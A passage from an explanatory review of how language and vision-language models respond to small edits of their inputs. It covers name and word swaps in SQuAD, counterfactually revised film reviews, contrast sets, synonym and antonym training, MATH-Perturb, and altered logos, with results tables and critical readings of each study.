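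The attack replaces names with others of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. It succeeds if the model gives the same answer with a higher probability than before the swap. The models had trained on SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD with over 43,000 unanswerable questions, so they could reply that a question had no answer. Here "no answer" is an ordinary label that a model can get right or wrong, unlike ⊥ for pictures.

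The attack succeeded on 54.7% of questions with name swaps and up to 95% with word swaps. Welbl and colleagues then inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind by hand:

| Altered question | Name swaps | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed, and needs a different answer or none | 84% | 51% |
| Still has the same answer | 5% | 15% |
| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
| Grammatical error | 6% | 10% |

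Multiplying each success rate by its share of valid attacks gives about 46% for name swaps and 48% for word swaps, so most of the apparent difference between them comes from invalid edits. Both figures probably underestimate how many questions have a valid attack, because the search stopped at its first success and might have found a valid edit if it had continued. But some attacks began from a wrong answer, which the 2020 definition excludes. The model's original answer was exactly right for only 56.4% of the vulnerable questions.

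Training on randomly altered questions labelled "no answer" cut the success rate of name swaps from 54.7% to 18.9%, while overall F1 stayed at 76.5%. F1 fell from 77.1% to 72.2% on answerable questions and rose from 76.0% to 80.7% on unanswerable ones, so part of the improvement may come from the model replying "no answer" more often. The training also raised F1 against Jia and Liang's distracting sentences from 66.0% to 70.3%. Reducing one failure therefore didn't increase the other here, perhaps because both attacks succeed when a model overlooks names and other details in the question.

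### Small edits written by people

Automatic swaps often produce odd sentences, so other researchers have asked people to write the edits. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers rewrite about 2,500 film reviews to fit the opposite label, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the review's rating from 3 stars to 8.

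The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews. SVM is a linear model based on word counts, and Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that processes the text in both directions.

| Model | Trained on originals: original / revised | Trained on both: original / revised |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% / 51.0% | 83.7% / 87.3% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% / 55.7% | 81.5% / 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% / 82.2% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

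With only two labels, a model that gets the original right and the revision wrong must have given both the same label. The SVM is right on 80% of the originals and 51% of the revisions, so it has an invariance failure on at least 80 − 51 = 29% of the pairs. For BERT, the minimum is about 5%.

This happens partly because linear models learn to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors rarely change a film's genre, so training on both versions breaks the association. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, because an SVM trained on the same total number of unedited reviews scored only 54.3% on the revisions. However, BERT classified reviews as original or revised with 77.3% accuracy, so the retrained models may also have learned features of the editors' writing.

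Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts write such edits for ten datasets. Each contrast set contains small variations on one test item, usually with a new correct answer. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every variation right. On DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic about a passage, the model's F1 fell from 79.9% on the original test items to 54.2% on the contrast sets, and it was consistent on 39.0% of the sets.

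To check whether the models did worse only because the edited items were harder, members of the team answered questions written by their colleagues for four of the datasets. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. Difficulty therefore explains some of the models' losses, but probably not most of them.

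One task shows the invariance failure clearly. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks, whereas in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it describes the demanding. The reported percentages for 150 such pairs imply these counts:

| Parser's result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right on both sentences | 26 |
| Right on the original only | 71 |
| Right on the edited sentence only | 43 |
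| Wrong on both | 10 |

Assuming the parser always chose one of the two plausible readings, it gave both sentences the same structure in 114 pairs (76%), and 71 of these are invariance failures. Gardner and colleagues say the parser is "almost always" unable to change its reading, which is a little strong for 76% of pairs.

They also say that a contrast set is not a collection of adversarial examples, because adversarial examples leave the correct label unchanged and contrast sets don't target a particular model. The first reason applies only to sensitivity examples. An edited item on which a model wrongly keeps its original answer meets every condition for an invariance example except the limit on distance from the original item.

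### When the edit rule gives the wrong label

Synonym swaps can change the meaning of a sentence, because most words have several meanings. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", which becomes "the whole competition of human kind". One of their published attacks replaces "continued" with "incessant", producing "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles". The model's answer changed, so the attack counted as a success, but it isn't obvious how a person should answer for that sentence. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier human studies, though, which found that synonym attacks usually preserve a sentence's meaning.

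Antonym swaps can also leave the label unchanged. If the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun", it follows that we should do something outdoors. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the advice strange, but the conclusion still follows. A model that keeps its answer is right, but the edit rule counts it as obstinate. To reduce such cases, Chen and colleagues attack only pairs whose label an antonym swap is likely to change.

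Human editors make fewer such mistakes, but they don't remove the problem. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revised reviews because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam, and found no acceptable revision for 60 originals. In a second task, about whether one sentence follows from another, three workers checked each edited pair. The researchers discarded about 9% of the data overall and chose the label themselves when workers disagreed, so every remaining pair has a definite label even if people had disagreed about it. Some accepted edits are slight. One changes "not all of the story makes full sense" to "some of the story makes sense", and both phrases could describe the same film.

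### Training against fickleness and obstinacy

Chen and colleagues used their edit rules to test whether protecting a model against one failure increases the other, as adversarial training can for digits. They trained BERT on two tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. SAFER replaces random words with synonyms during training, and A2T is a form of adversarial training for text. Balanced adversarial training, their own method, uses both synonyms and antonyms. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

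| Training | MNLI: synonyms | MNLI: antonyms | QQP: synonyms | QQP: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER gave the strongest protection against synonym attacks but also made antonym attacks more successful on both tasks. RoBERTa, a related model, showed the same pattern. A2T, however, made BERT less vulnerable to both kinds of attack. When the researchers added or removed "not" instead of swapping antonyms, they found a trade-off for SAFER on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. The evidence therefore supports a trade-off for some combinations of training method and edit type, but doesn't establish a general one.

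The choice of synonyms may contribute to it. The researchers treated words as synonyms if their word vectors were close, and these vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so some may end up on each other's lists. Training a model to ignore such a swap would cause an invariance failure. The experiments don't test this explanation.

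Balanced training adds a penalty based on distances between the model's internal representations. With x_f as the synonym version, x_o as the antonym version and m as a chosen margin, the better of its two forms uses

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big).$$

Suppose m is 1, the synonym version is at distance 0.2, and the antonym version is at distance 0.3. The penalty is then 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9, and training lowers it by moving the synonym version closer and the antonym version farther away. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was about the same with this penalty (84.7%) as with ordinary training (84.0%).

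The fall in successful antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3% is harder to interpret, because training and testing use the same kind of antonym swap. A model that changed its answer after every antonym swap would score perfectly on this test but would be wrong about the outdoor plans in bad weather. Testing the model on human-labelled antonym edits, including some that keep the original label, would show how much of the improvement is real.

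### Mathematical problems with new answers

Large language models can solve many published mathematics problems, but they may have seen those problems or similar ones in training. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve PhD students make small edits to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a popular collection. The students wrote two versions of each problem, a simple edit that the original method still solves and a hard edit that requires a different method. Both edits change the correct answer.

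One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit next to each other. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are sets of neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a chosen order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible orders put the middle person second, so the answer falls to 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten wrong ones, it treated the new condition as the old one and followed the original reasoning.

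| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Results on the simple edits show that the strongest models don't generally ignore changes. A model that repeated the original answer would fail on both kinds of edit, but o1-mini did at least as well on the simple edits as on the original problems. The lower scores on the hard edits could come from ignoring the change or from the extra mathematics those problems require. Some contain polynomials of higher degree or numbers too large for trial and error. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard edits make the problems more complex. There is no human comparison, like the one for contrast sets, to show how much harder they are.

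To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's wrong solutions to hard versions of problems it could solve in an easier form. They attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning the model assumed the original problem's conditions or applied its method without checking that it still worked. For o1-mini, this would be about 8% of all the edited problems, though with only 20 cases it could plausibly be from 4% to 13%. Even this may overstate the invariance failures, because applying the original method to new numbers can give a new wrong answer. Counting how often a wrong answer matches the original problem's answer would be a stricter test, and a computer could do it for every model.

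These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much better at mathematics. The scores therefore don't show how often current models ignore an edit.

### Familiar pictures with an extra part

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of well-known subjects, including animals, logos and chess boards, and asked models questions about them. If someone adds a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo and a model still counts three, that is an invariance failure. The label is more certain here than with most text edits, because anyone can count the stripes. Across seven kinds of picture, leading models of the time averaged only 17.05% accuracy at counting.

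The low score could mean that the models defaulted to the usual number or that they counted badly. Testing them on the unaltered logo wouldn't show which, because a model can answer "three" from memory. Removing the background is more informative because it leaves the number of parts unchanged. Doing so raised accuracy by 21.09 points, so the background contributed to the errors. Vo and colleagues say this nearly doubled accuracy, but adding 21 points to 17 would more than double it, so the two figures presumably have different baselines.

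As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined. *CounterCount* (2026) also studies how prior knowledge biases the way these models count. Showing a model four stripes in an unfamiliar design could separate the two explanations. If it counts those correctly but still counts three on the altered Adidas logo, poor counting can't explain the error.
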